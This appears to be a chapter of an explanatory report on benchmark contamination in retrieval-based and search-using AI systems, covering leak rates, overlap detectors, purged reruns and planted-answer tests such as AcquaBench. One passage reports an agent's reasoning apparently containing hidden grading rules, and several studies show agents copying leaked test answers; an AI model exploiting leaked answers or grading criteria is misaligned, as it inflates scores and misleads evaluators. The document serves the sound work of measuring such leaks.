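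The symbols from the inflation formula help to separate the two effects. As before, c and a are the accuracies on leaked questions with and without the leak, and b is the accuracy on the rest. The difference that a simple comparison shows is

c − b = (c − a) + (a − b)

The first part, c − a, is the effect of the leak. The second part, a − b, is the difference in difficulty, which is negative when the leaked questions are harder. If the two parts cancel out, their sum does not show the leak.

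If the leaked test samples are harder than the rest, comparing scores on the two groups can make a leak appear to lower a score that it raised. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examines models that learn from people's ratings to judge image captions, and a benchmark in which some test samples are duplicates of training samples. The score is a rank correlation with people's ratings, multiplied by 100. After three rounds of training on the original data, a model called Pearl scored 36.6 on the duplicated samples, about 21 points below its 57.2 on the others. When the researchers trained Pearl without the duplicates, it scored only 28.9 on the same samples, so the leak had added nearly 8 points on samples that were much harder to begin with. Having less training data doesn't explain the drop, because removing other samples at random left the score at 36.2.

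The bias goes the other way when leaked questions are easier, as they probably were in Natural Questions. The estimate that repeats raised Fusion-in-Decoder's score by 10 points is therefore probably too high, because it attributes all of c − b to the leak.

Marking every leaked question as wrong can exaggerate the effect further. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this for models that can write out test questions from their training data. The average score of one such model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, falls from 85.2% to 68.6% across 20 benchmarks. This method assumes that the model would have got every leaked question wrong without the leak, although it would surely have got some right. The fall of 16.6 points is therefore an upper limit on the inflation from the leaks that the researchers detected.

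### Medical questions and three kinds of leak

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak. In metadata leakage, the search results include a link that seems to lead to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that has the wording of the question or its source, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page has both the question and the answer.

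They tested an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical, biological and chemical questions. The table groups the questions by whether the agent found an explicit answer. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts and accuracies for smaller groups.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy when found | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 84.7% |
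| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, checked subset | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.3% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and many revision sites have copied them. The agent found the answers to 507 of these questions. If they were as hard as the rest, the leak added about 2.5 points to the agent's score. On the same assumption, leaks added about 1.5 points on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam and less than half a point on each of the other four benchmarks.

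Wang and colleagues report that leaks can raise scores by more, up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions with no suspicious link in the search results (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 percentage points. The rest of the gap could come from weaker hints, a difference in difficulty or chance, since the standard error on a test this small is about 3.5 points.

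The same comparison gives the opposite result on MedMCQA. The agent got 90.2% right when no suspicious link appeared and 86.1% when one did, even though the second group included all the questions with leaked answers. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume the groups are about equally difficult, but this result makes that doubtful. The agent may simply have searched more on questions it found hard. Its accuracy was lowest, at 61.7%, on questions where it found the wording but no answer.

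Tracking the agent's provisional answers shows how its accuracy changed on the same questions. On MedMCQA, 19% of these answers were correct when the agent came across an explicit answer, and 79% were correct one step later. On MedQA, the share rose from 8% to 90%. The starting figures are too low because the researchers counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong. Still, such a large increase in a single step is strong evidence that the agent was using what it had found.

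A high leak rate doesn't always mean a large increase in the score. On the first 100 questions of MedQA, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leak could add little to its score. Those two scores don't show whether it copied the answers or already knew them. Another commercial agent, Step Deep Research, had a leak rate of 9% and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

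A third agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it searches selected sources instead of the whole web. One of those sources is PubMed, a database of medical research. The questions in another test, PubMedQA, come from PubMed articles, so the test and the material available to Valyu shared a source, as with the Greek logic problems. When Wang and colleagues tested Valyu on PubMedQA, they found leaks for most of the questions. They give the rate as 78% in one place and as 65 out of 100 questions in another.

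## How can overlap be found?

How much overlap researchers find depends on how they look for it. In Natural Questions, a word-for-word comparison would have missed all the repeated questions that annotators found by reading pairs. Reading pairs is slow, and a test of 1,000 messages with a reference set of 5,000 gives 5 million pairs, so designers use software for most of the comparisons.

### Five checks on one question

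Suppose a test includes the question "In what year did the town of Harwick open its first public library?" (the town is invented). The reference set contains three questions that might match it:

- a copy without the capital letters or question mark
- a rewording, "When did Harwick residents first get a library that anyone could use?"
- a different question, "In what year did the town of Harwick open its first railway station?"

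The simplest check is normalised exact match. The software converts all letters to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and tests whether the two texts are then identical, so it finds only direct copies.

A word-run check looks for n consecutive words that appear in both texts. The library and railway questions begin with the same 11 words, so a rule that flags any shared run of ten words raises a false alarm. The rewording shares no two consecutive words with the test question, so the same rule misses it.

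The longest common substring is the longest stretch of characters that two texts share, counting spaces. Dividing its length by the length of the test question gives a score between 0 and 1. After normalising, the test question has 66 characters. It shares 52 in a row with the railway question and 9 in a row with the rewording, which gives scores of about 0.79 (52/66) and 0.14 (9/66).

An embedding check flags pairs of questions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above some threshold. Finally, a language model can act as a judge of whether two questions ask the same thing. In this table, the embedding scores and the judge's answers are invented, and the other results are calculated.

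| Check | Copy | Rewording | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised exact match | Match | No match | No match |
| Longest shared run | 13 words | 1 word | 11 words |
| Common substring ÷ question length | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Judge | Same | Same | Different |

The three text checks all miss the rewording. Lowering the threshold for word runs or substrings doesn't help, because on both measures the railway question is closer to the test question than the rewording is. Embedding scores have the same problem here, since a threshold of 0.80 flags both questions and 0.85 flags only the railway question. The judge gets all three right, though real judges make mistakes too.

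### Reworded and translated questions

In the best-known demonstration of this problem, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, 2023) had a strong language model reword the questions and options in MMLU, trained Llama 2 models on the reworded versions, and tested them on the original questions. The model with 13 billion weights scored 85.9%, about as high as GPT-4 at the time. Without this training, it had scored 54.8% when given five solved examples in its prompt. Training on a Chinese translation of the questions and options gave 80.9%.

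These scores come from training, not from lookup, but someone who checks a reference set has to find the same kinds of copies.

Yang and colleagues tested several checks on three MMLU subjects. For each subject and type of rewording, they used 100 pairs that matched a question with its rewording and 100 random pairs. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pairs that really match) and recall R (the share of matching pairs that the check flags):

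F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| Check | Algebra, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, English | Sociology, Chinese | US history, English | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search, then a judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

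The zeros for word runs are partly due to the design. If a text check could still match a rewording to its original, the researchers had the model try again. Accidental rewordings won't all be so thorough.

The word-run check can also raise false alarms on multiple-choice tests. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different algebra questions with the same four options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". The options alone are long enough to trigger the check.

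Ordinary embeddings found most of the English rewordings but hardly any translations. Multilingual embeddings found the translations but missed nearly all of the English rewordings in US history. Both used a threshold of 0.5, but no single threshold would have suited every subject. Algebra questions tend to resemble one another, so a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated pairs. A threshold of 0.8 would work for algebra but miss rewordings in sociology.

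The method in the last row uses embeddings to find the k stored questions closest to each test question, then has a model such as GPT-4 judge each pair. With k = 5, the company would need 5,000 judgements instead of 5 million. This method had the highest average score, but ordinary embeddings did slightly better on English rewordings in algebra and sociology. The statement by Yang, Chiang and colleagues in a blog post about the work that it had the highest scores is therefore true only of the average. The main advantage of adding a judge is that the method never did badly; its lowest score was 0.94.

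The judge can only assess pairs that the search finds, and the search may miss a translated copy if its embeddings handle only one language. For a reference set, one remedy is to also search with the system's own retriever, because a copy that this retriever never finds can't affect the answer.

The method also found real overlap between the training and test parts of MATH. The test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" A pair of GSM8K questions about people's ages, one from the training set and one from the test set, is harder to classify because only the names and numbers differ. Yang and colleagues left open whether such pairs count as overlap, so a designer has to decide before writing the judge's instructions.

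### Checking for the answer as well as the question

A labelled reference set stores each question with its answer, so anyone who finds a test question there has also found the answer. Web pages and other documents may contain the question without the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore used two checks in their study of medical research agents. They measured the longest common substring to see whether a page contained the question's wording, and they had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer.

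On the Medbullets questions, the judge had 100% precision and 83.3% recall against human labels. The agent found answers to only about 3% of these 298 questions, so the recall figure must depend on very few cases (10 out of 12 would give 83.3%). On MedQA, people checked only the cases the judge had flagged and agreed with 94.85% of them, which measures precision but not how many leaks the judge missed.

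In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) check whether a multiple-choice question appears on the web. Their tool searches Google for the question with its correct answer, and GPT-5 judges whether any result contains the question exactly or almost exactly. They compared the tool's output with labels for 229 questions that annotators had looked up on four search engines.

The tool agreed with the annotators on 71% of the questions. Its precision of 0.86 and F1 score of 0.68 imply a recall of about 0.56, so it missed about 44% of the questions that the annotators had found online. Balepur and colleagues explain that Google's search API returns only some of the results that its public site does. A simple rule that flagged every question with at least one search result did slightly better than GPT-5.

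They also tried Infini-Gram, which looks up exact text in large collections of training data. It agreed with the annotators significantly less often than the web search did. Exact lookup misses altered questions, but the comparison also favours web search because the annotators recorded whether a question was online. If a question was online but not in the collection, Infini-Gram would correctly find nothing and still be marked wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence against using exact lookup on a known collection, such as the company's own messages.

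### Filtering very large stores

The largest stores hold ordinary documents, some of which contain test questions. Developers can filter a store before they build the search index, or filter only the results of each search.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) filtered documents after retrieval. Their datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens, and rebuilding its index for every version of the filter would have taken too much computation. For each question, they retrieved a large number of documents, removed those that overlapped with the test, and gave the model the top three that remained.

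One study used Jaccard similarity to measure overlap with question-answering tests. This is the number of distinct 13-word runs that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct 13-word runs in the two texts combined. The study removed documents that scored 80% or more. For tests of next-word prediction, it removed documents that shared a run of 32 words with the test text, and also tried a stricter limit of eight words.

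Llama 2 7B predicted the next word much better without a filter, and its predictions got worse as the filter became stricter, so much of retrieval's benefit had come from overlapping text. Retrieval still helped with the eight-word limit. Filtering made little difference on Natural Questions, probably because the store overlapped less with that test, according to Shao and colleagues.

Another possible reason is that the filter missed some of the overlap. The question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" has eight words, so it contains no 13-word runs to compare. The filter can also miss longer questions when they are part of a long passage. A 30-word question has 18 runs of 13 words, and a 256-word passage has 244. Even if the passage contains the whole question and its answer, the Jaccard similarity between the question and the passage is only 18/244, or about 7%.

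Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, removed paragraphs with a Jaccard similarity above 70% to any test question before indexing CompactDS, their store of about 380 billion words. In tests on eight of the store's sources, the filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU and two other sets of exam questions, but raised them slightly on GPQA and considerably on MATH. The researchers suspect that repeated text from the question had disrupted the model's written reasoning on GPQA and MATH.

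They used a stricter rule for web search, removing any retrieved paragraph that shared even one run of 13 words with the question. They also blocked Hugging Face. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Web search without the filter | Web search with the filter | Share of the gain that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
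| MMLU | 68.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 55% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 41% |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the filter removed more than half of the apparent benefit of web search. Some of this may not have been leakage, because a paragraph can quote 13 words of a question and give useful background without the answer. GPQA has only 448 questions, so its 1.4-point drop is about six questions.

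### Where to set the threshold

A strict threshold misses copies, which tends to make the reported accuracy too high. A loose one wrongly flags and removes examples that the system could fairly have used, which tends to make the reported accuracy too low.

Even a fairly good check can leave a noticeable leak. If 30% of test questions have a copy in the reference set and the check finds 83.3% of the copies, 5% of the test questions still have a copy there after the found ones are removed. In the earlier example, an overlap of that size added 1.75 points to the score.

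A check is less likely to find every copy of a question when there are several. If a question has three copies and the check has an independent 83.3% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 58% of the time. Removing the question from the test is safer than removing its copies, because the check needs to find only one copy, which it does more than 99% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a check that misses one translation will probably miss another.

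False alarms make up a larger share of flagged pairs in real use than in a test with equal numbers of matching and random pairs. Suppose a check has 95% recall and wrongly flags 5% of pairs that don't match. On 100 pairs of each kind, its precision is 95%. But if only 20 of the company's 1,000 closest pairs really match, the check flags 19 of those and 49 others, so its precision is 28%. The true figure could be lower, because close pairs that don't match are harder to distinguish from real matches than random pairs are.

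Losing 49 of its thousands of billing messages would hardly affect the company, but a team with ten stored messages might lose most of its examples. The 68 flagged pairs are few enough that staff could read them all and remove only the real matches. A loose threshold, with a judge or a person checking the flagged pairs, therefore usually works better than one strict threshold.

### Looking for test answers in the weights

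The company can search its reference set for overlap because it has a full list of the contents. Developers rarely publish a model's full training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of training contamination in the model's behaviour.

The November 2026 study *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for leaked questions in four base models, which are models that haven't yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They then compared its output with the other questions in the test. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

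By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. ERNIE also reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from one HumanEval task.

Such a strict rule makes false alarms rare but not impossible. All four models seemed to reproduce 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its questions come in pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model may be able to work out one from the other. Missed overlap is harder to rule out, because a model might have learned an answer without being able to write out the question word for word. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean.

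The same study looked for hidden test content in the reasoning of AI agents. On nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning appeared to include grading rules that were missing from its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3's reasoning appeared to do so on one task. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some of the rules may have been reasonable guesses.

Statistical detectors don't need a model to write out the test, but they are less reliable. In June 2026, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, reported on three of them, using 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, or 60%, counting inconclusive results as failures. Each detector had a different weakness:

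| Detector | What it compares | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The probabilities a model gives to the suspect text and to similar text it never trained on | The two texts can differ in style or difficulty |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect text and imitations written by another model | Benchmarks are too small to produce good imitations |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without another example from the same dataset | Parts of a dataset that the model has and hasn't trained on get similar scores |

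LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged the training parts of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, as training data for OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is published. It made this mistake at all three model sizes. The researchers suggest this happened because the training and test parts of these benchmarks differ in ways unrelated to the model's training.

Many of Post-Hoc Dataset Inference's failures came from having too little text. With 2,000 documents from each source, it got only 12 of 32 results right, because a simple classifier could easily tell the imitations from the real text. It got 23 right when the model that produced the imitations was trained on nearly all the available text, but few benchmarks have that much. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these detectors can't yet replace openness about training data.

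A frozen model needs both kinds of check, because removing answers from the reference set doesn't remove them from the weights, and a model that never trained on the answers can still look up any left in the reference set. For the company's private messages, the reference set is the more likely source of a leak, since an outside developer has probably never had access to them. A public benchmark may have leaked through the weights as well as the reference set, so a clean reference set doesn't rule out a leak.

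## How can one tell whether a score depended on leaked answers?

An overlap check can show that the answer to a test question was available to the system, but not that the system used it. The model might have answered correctly without it, or the flagged text might not contain the answer. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that a check of the model's training data flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading tests. When the researchers inspected some of the matches, they found the passages that the questions were about, but never the questions with their answers.

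Researchers can test whether a score depended on leaked answers in three ways. They can leave the flagged questions out of the score, rerun them after removing the stored copies from the reference set, or keep the copies and give them wrong labels.

### One leak, three tests

Suppose a system gets 720 of 1,000 test questions right, and an overlap check flags 40 of the questions. The system got 38 of those 40 right, and 682 of the other 960. The table shows made-up results for each test.

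| Version of the test | Flagged questions | Other questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reference set | 38 of 40 | 682 of 960 | 72.0% |
| Without the flagged questions | – | 682 of 960 | 71.0% |
| Purged reference set | 26 of 40 | 682 of 960 | 70.8% |
| Wrong labels on the stored copies | 4 of 40 | 682 of 960 | 68.6% |

The estimated effect of the leak is 1.0 points if the flagged questions are left out and 1.2 points if the purged rerun is used. The rerun gives the better estimate because it compares the system's results on the same questions. Without the leak, the system got 65% of the flagged questions right, compared with 71.0% of the others, so the flagged questions were harder than average. Leaving them out assumes that the system would have scored 71.0% on them too. The inflation formula gives the same result as the rerun: 0.04 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.012, or 1.2 points.

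The two estimates are close here because only 4% of the questions leaked. If 30% had leaked and the accuracies stayed the same, the estimated inflation would be 7.2 points from leaving out the flagged questions and 9.0 points from the rerun.

### Leaving out the flagged questions

Scoring a model only on the benchmark questions not flagged as overlapping with its training data needs no further runs, so it is often the only practical test when the leak is in that data. The GPT-3 researchers had meant to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore scored GPT-3 on the unflagged part of each benchmark, and most scores hardly changed.

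One exception was PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The check flagged 29% of its questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. But a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise far less, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

In a set of word puzzles, the check flagged trivial items such as reversing "kayak", which is spelled the same backwards. Removing them made the test harder, so the score fell even though no answers had leaked. Easier unflagged questions can also hide a real leak, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to explain their results because so many benchmarks showed almost no change.

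A significance test can show that a high score on flagged questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether the cause is leaked answers or easier questions. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its models of that name, compares scores on groups of questions with different amounts of overlap against the scores expected from random samples of the same size. It treats a benchmark as affected only if all four groups differ from expectation by more than two standard deviations. In the example, a random sample of 40 questions would have an expected score of 72% and a standard error of about 7 points. The flagged questions' 95% is more than three standard errors above that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

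### Rerunning with a purged reference set

In a purged rerun, the designers delete the overlapping entries and run the questions again with the same model, prompt format and settings. When the leak is in the training data, the same test requires training a new model. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of training data, removed text that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and trained another model with 7 billion weights. Its scores were no lower, so the overlap probably hadn't raised the original results.

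With a frozen model, the designers only have to edit the reference set. If the model always gives its most probable answer, they can skip every question whose retrieved examples stay the same. They still need to rerun any unflagged question that used a deleted entry, though in the example none of those answers change. A system with a fixed steering vector takes more work because the vector averages many stored examples. The designers have to recalculate it without the leaked ones and rerun the whole test.

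The rerun depends on an accurate overlap check, since missed copies make the estimated inflation too low and false alarms can make it too high. Blocking a whole website, as Han and colleagues did with search agents, has a similar drawback because it also removes legitimate pages.

Removing documents that overlap with a benchmark can raise a model's score. Shao and colleagues reran Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions with differently filtered versions of their document store. Filtering lowered accuracy when the store was small but raised it when the store was large. In the large store, the overlapping documents may have been taking the place of more useful ones.

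### How precise is the estimate?

The purge lowered the number of correct answers from 720 to 708. Suppose 13 right answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right. Each question has a difference of 1 if the system got it right only with the full reference set, −1 if it got it right only with the purged one, and 0 if the result was the same both times. The average difference is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points.

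A paired bootstrap shows how much this average might vary. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. It does this several thousand times, sorts the averages and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining averages span a 95% interval, here about 0.5 to 2.0 points. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this procedure to compare training methods, with 1,000 draws and the same drawn questions for every method. It counts a difference as significant if the interval excludes zero.

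The calculation is paired because each question serves as its own comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such question-level differences and gives formulas for their standard errors. If dᵢ is the difference for question i, d̄ is the average and n is the number of questions, the usual formula is

standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²] / n

This gives 0.37 points. If the designers instead treated the two runs as separate tests on different questions, the standard error would be about 2.0 points and the interval would run from −2.8 to 5.2, so they couldn't tell whether the leak had any effect.

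The interval estimates the inflation on other tests of the same kind with the same rate of leaks. On these 1,000 questions, the purge lowered the score by exactly 1.2 points. The interval doesn't account for error from copies that the check missed. The corrected accuracy of 70.8% has a separate margin of about 2.8 points either way.

If the model picks words at random, some answers will change between runs even if nobody edits the reference set. Running the full version of the set twice shows how many. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise. In one comparison in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging the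 results over five successive versions of each model.

The program should draw related questions as a group. If a customer wrote three times about the same parcel, the system will probably get all three messages right or all three wrong, so they provide less information than three unrelated messages. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in groups of six that share the same background material. Drawing whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

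### Replacing the label

Purging a copied test example from the reference set removes the leaked answer, but it also lets another example take the copy's place. Label replacement changes only the copy's label. The system still finds the same text, so a fall in accuracy must come from the changed label.

Lyu, Min and colleagues measured the copying effect this way. If the model is right equally often in both runs when it doesn't copy, then its accuracy with correct labels minus its accuracy with wrong labels equals q, the probability that it copies. In the example, q is (38 − 4)/40 = 0.85, so the model seems to copy about 85% of the time.

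Across the whole test, the system answered 34 more questions correctly with correct labels than with wrong ones. That 3.4-point gap overstates the effect of the leak, which added only 1.2 points to the score. Compared with the purged set, correct labels added 12 right answers, and wrong labels removed 22. Replacing the labels therefore shows whether the system relies on stored answers, while rerunning the test with the purged set shows how much those answers raised the score.

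The two tests can also legitimately disagree. Gemini Deep Research did almost as well on MedQA without web search as with it, so a purged rerun could show at most a small effect. Wrong answers on the pages it visited would still show whether it was copying from them.

### AcquaBench

The most thorough test of this kind is AcquaBench, from July 2026. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) compared how AI agents behaved when a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer was planted. They used questions from HotpotQA, which come with Wikipedia passages and require combining facts.

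In the clean condition, the agent could search only the passages supplied with the question, which included the evidence it needed. In the correct-answer condition, Luo and Peng added a short sentence to one of those passages, stating the correct answer. The wrong-answer condition used the same sentence in the same passage, but replaced the correct answer with a name, number or phrase that answered another question. A program excluded candidates that contained the correct answer or formed part of it, then picked one of a similar type and length. Luo and Peng finalized all the added sentences before running any agent.

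One question asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the clean condition, Llama 3.1 8B named three people and got it wrong. After reading a planted sentence that named Alain Robbe-Grillet, it gave that correct answer. When the sentence named "Oldham County" instead, the model answered "Oldham County". The false answer was evidently only loosely matched to the correct one, since a county can't write a screenplay.

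Each agent reached the passages by four routes: a document search, a lookup tool, a memory and messages to a second agent. All four used the same search program and returned the same five passages for the same query. Only the name of the action and the format of the results differed, so Luo and Peng didn't count the routes as independent tests. With 135 questions and four routes, each model had 540 results per condition. To calculate the intervals, they resampled whole questions 5,000 times, keeping each question's routes and conditions together.

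| Model | Clean | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added | Correct minus wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points (13.5 to 24.8) |

The models used the planted answers. Correct ones raised accuracy by 11 to 18 points over the clean condition, and wrong ones lowered it by 7 to 8. Accuracy was higher with correct planted answers than with wrong ones for every model and route. For the memory route, the difference was 22.2 to 28.9 points.

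The agents might have been responding to something odd about the planted text, such as its title or its repetition of the question's wording. Luo and Peng removed these features and tested Llama again with document search. It got 40.7% right in the clean condition, 63.0% with correct answers planted and 38.5% with wrong ones planted, so the effect didn't depend on those features.

The leak also hid the larger Qwen model's advantage over the smaller one. In the clean condition, the larger model led by 5.0 points (interval 0.2 to 10.2). With correct answers available, the lead became −0.6 points (interval −5.2 to 4.1), which doesn't show that the smaller model had become better.

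### When the answer is in two places

Luo and Peng also tested a detector that looks for a single passage containing both the question and the agent's answer. It scores each passage by multiplying the share of the question's words found there by the share of the answer's words found there, then takes the highest score. A passage with 80% of the question's words and the whole answer would score 0.8.

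The detector worked well on the single planted sentences. For every model, it scored a success that depended on a planted answer higher than a success from the clean condition at least 92% of the time.

For another 36 questions, the researchers split the answer between two passages. For a question about who a film was dedicated to, they wrote in one passage that it was dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed" and in another that this key stood for Sam Phillips. Qwen2.5 32B combined the passages and answered correctly, but the detector's score was only 0.118 because neither passage contained both the question's wording and the answer.

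Scores were still higher with correct answers than with wrong ones, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for Qwen2.5 32B. But the detector now scored the leak-dependent success higher only 38% of the time for Llama and 14% for Qwen, which is worse than guessing. This was partly due to selection, since Luo and Peng kept only split answers that no single passage would reveal. The result shows that the detector can miss such leaks, but not that they are common. Much of Qwen's 14.6-point gap came from wrong answers lowering its score. Correct answers raised its score by only 4.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

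A third version shows that a leak can even lower a score. The researchers planted shortened or reformatted answers for 38 questions, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street". Qwen's accuracy was 10.5 points lower than in the clean condition. The scoring program still checked answers against the original wording, so an agent that copied a leaked answer could lose a mark.

Luo and Peng acknowledge several limits to their results. All the questions come from one benchmark, and the 15 they had to exclude from the main test had much longer answers, averaging about eight words instead of two or three. They planted the leaks themselves, so the results don't show how often leaks occur naturally. The gap between planting correct and wrong answers combines the help from the correct ones with the harm from the wrong ones, and because it is an average, it doesn't show what caused any single success.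 The models are fairly old and small, and the planted sentences were statements in documents rather than labelled examples.

### Scores at different levels of overlap

Overlap also comes in degrees, since a stored text may share anything from a few words to a whole page with the test. In 2021, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* measured how the performance of Retro, its retrieval model, changed as the researchers allowed more overlap. They divided the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and found each chunk's ten nearest neighbours in the training data. If the longest run of tokens that a chunk C shared with any neighbour was s, and the chunk had m tokens, its overlap was

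r(C) = s/m

They then calculated bits per byte using only the chunks with an overlap of at most α:

bits per byte at α = [sum of −log₂ p(C) over chunks with r(C) ≤ α] / [number of bytes in those chunks]

At α = 1, every chunk counts, so the result is the ordinary score. Lowering α removes the chunks with the most overlap. This is a form of leaving questions out, but the researchers also calculated the curve for a model without retrieval. Both models are scored on the same chunks at each value of α, so a difference in difficulty can't by itself explain the gap between their scores.

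Retro gained more from overlap than the ordinary model did, and the effect could be very large. On some Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval, 20.33 with retrieval from 1% of the store, and 3.92 with retrieval from the whole store of about 1.8 trillion tokens. The researchers had removed closely matching documents, but some copies remained, including nearly all of the opening of an article about the actor Daniel Radcliffe.

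Even so, Retro kept its lead at α = 12.5%, the level with fewer than eight consecutive shared tokens. On news summaries that the store didn't contain, its small advantage was about the same at every level of overlap. The researchers concluded that Retro could use retrieved text without copying long passages.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, challenged this conclusion. They built their own version of Retro and measured the loss on single tokens instead of whole chunks. Retrieval reduced the average loss (−log p per token) by 11%, but almost all of the improvement came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text. For the other tokens, retrieval slightly increased the loss overall. When a token completed a run of five tokens shared with the retrieved text, the loss was only 6% of that for tokens with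 no overlap. A chunk that shares fewer than eight tokens in a row can still contain many of these short runs, so Retro's advantage at low overlap may also have come from copying.

Their version used only about 2.5% as much data as the original, and they made the comparison by switching retrieval off rather than training a separate model without it. Copying a few words isn't necessarily a leak, since a system that takes a name from a relevant article is using a document store as intended.

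Neither study shows how a labelled reference set would affect a frozen model, because the researchers trained Retro to use retrieved text and its store held plain documents. The company could draw a similar curve by comparing accuracy with and without its reference set on messages at different distances from their nearest stored example. It would have to measure overlap between the messages, excluding the labels, because each label is a one-word team name that thousands of unrelated messages share.

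## How should a test with a reference set be set up and reported?

Preventing a leak is easier than measuring one afterwards. The steps below are in the order designers should take them, because any choice they make after seeing test results can carry information about the answers into the system.

### Decide what the score should describe

If the company wants to know how many of next month's messages its whole system will sort correctly, the test should contain about the same proportion of repeated complaints as real use. It needs a test without repeats to find out whether the model can choose the right team for a complaint unlike any already stored.

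In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, whose scores are good evidence of how well a model solves school maths problems but weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, although people sometimes use them that way.

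### Keep related questions together

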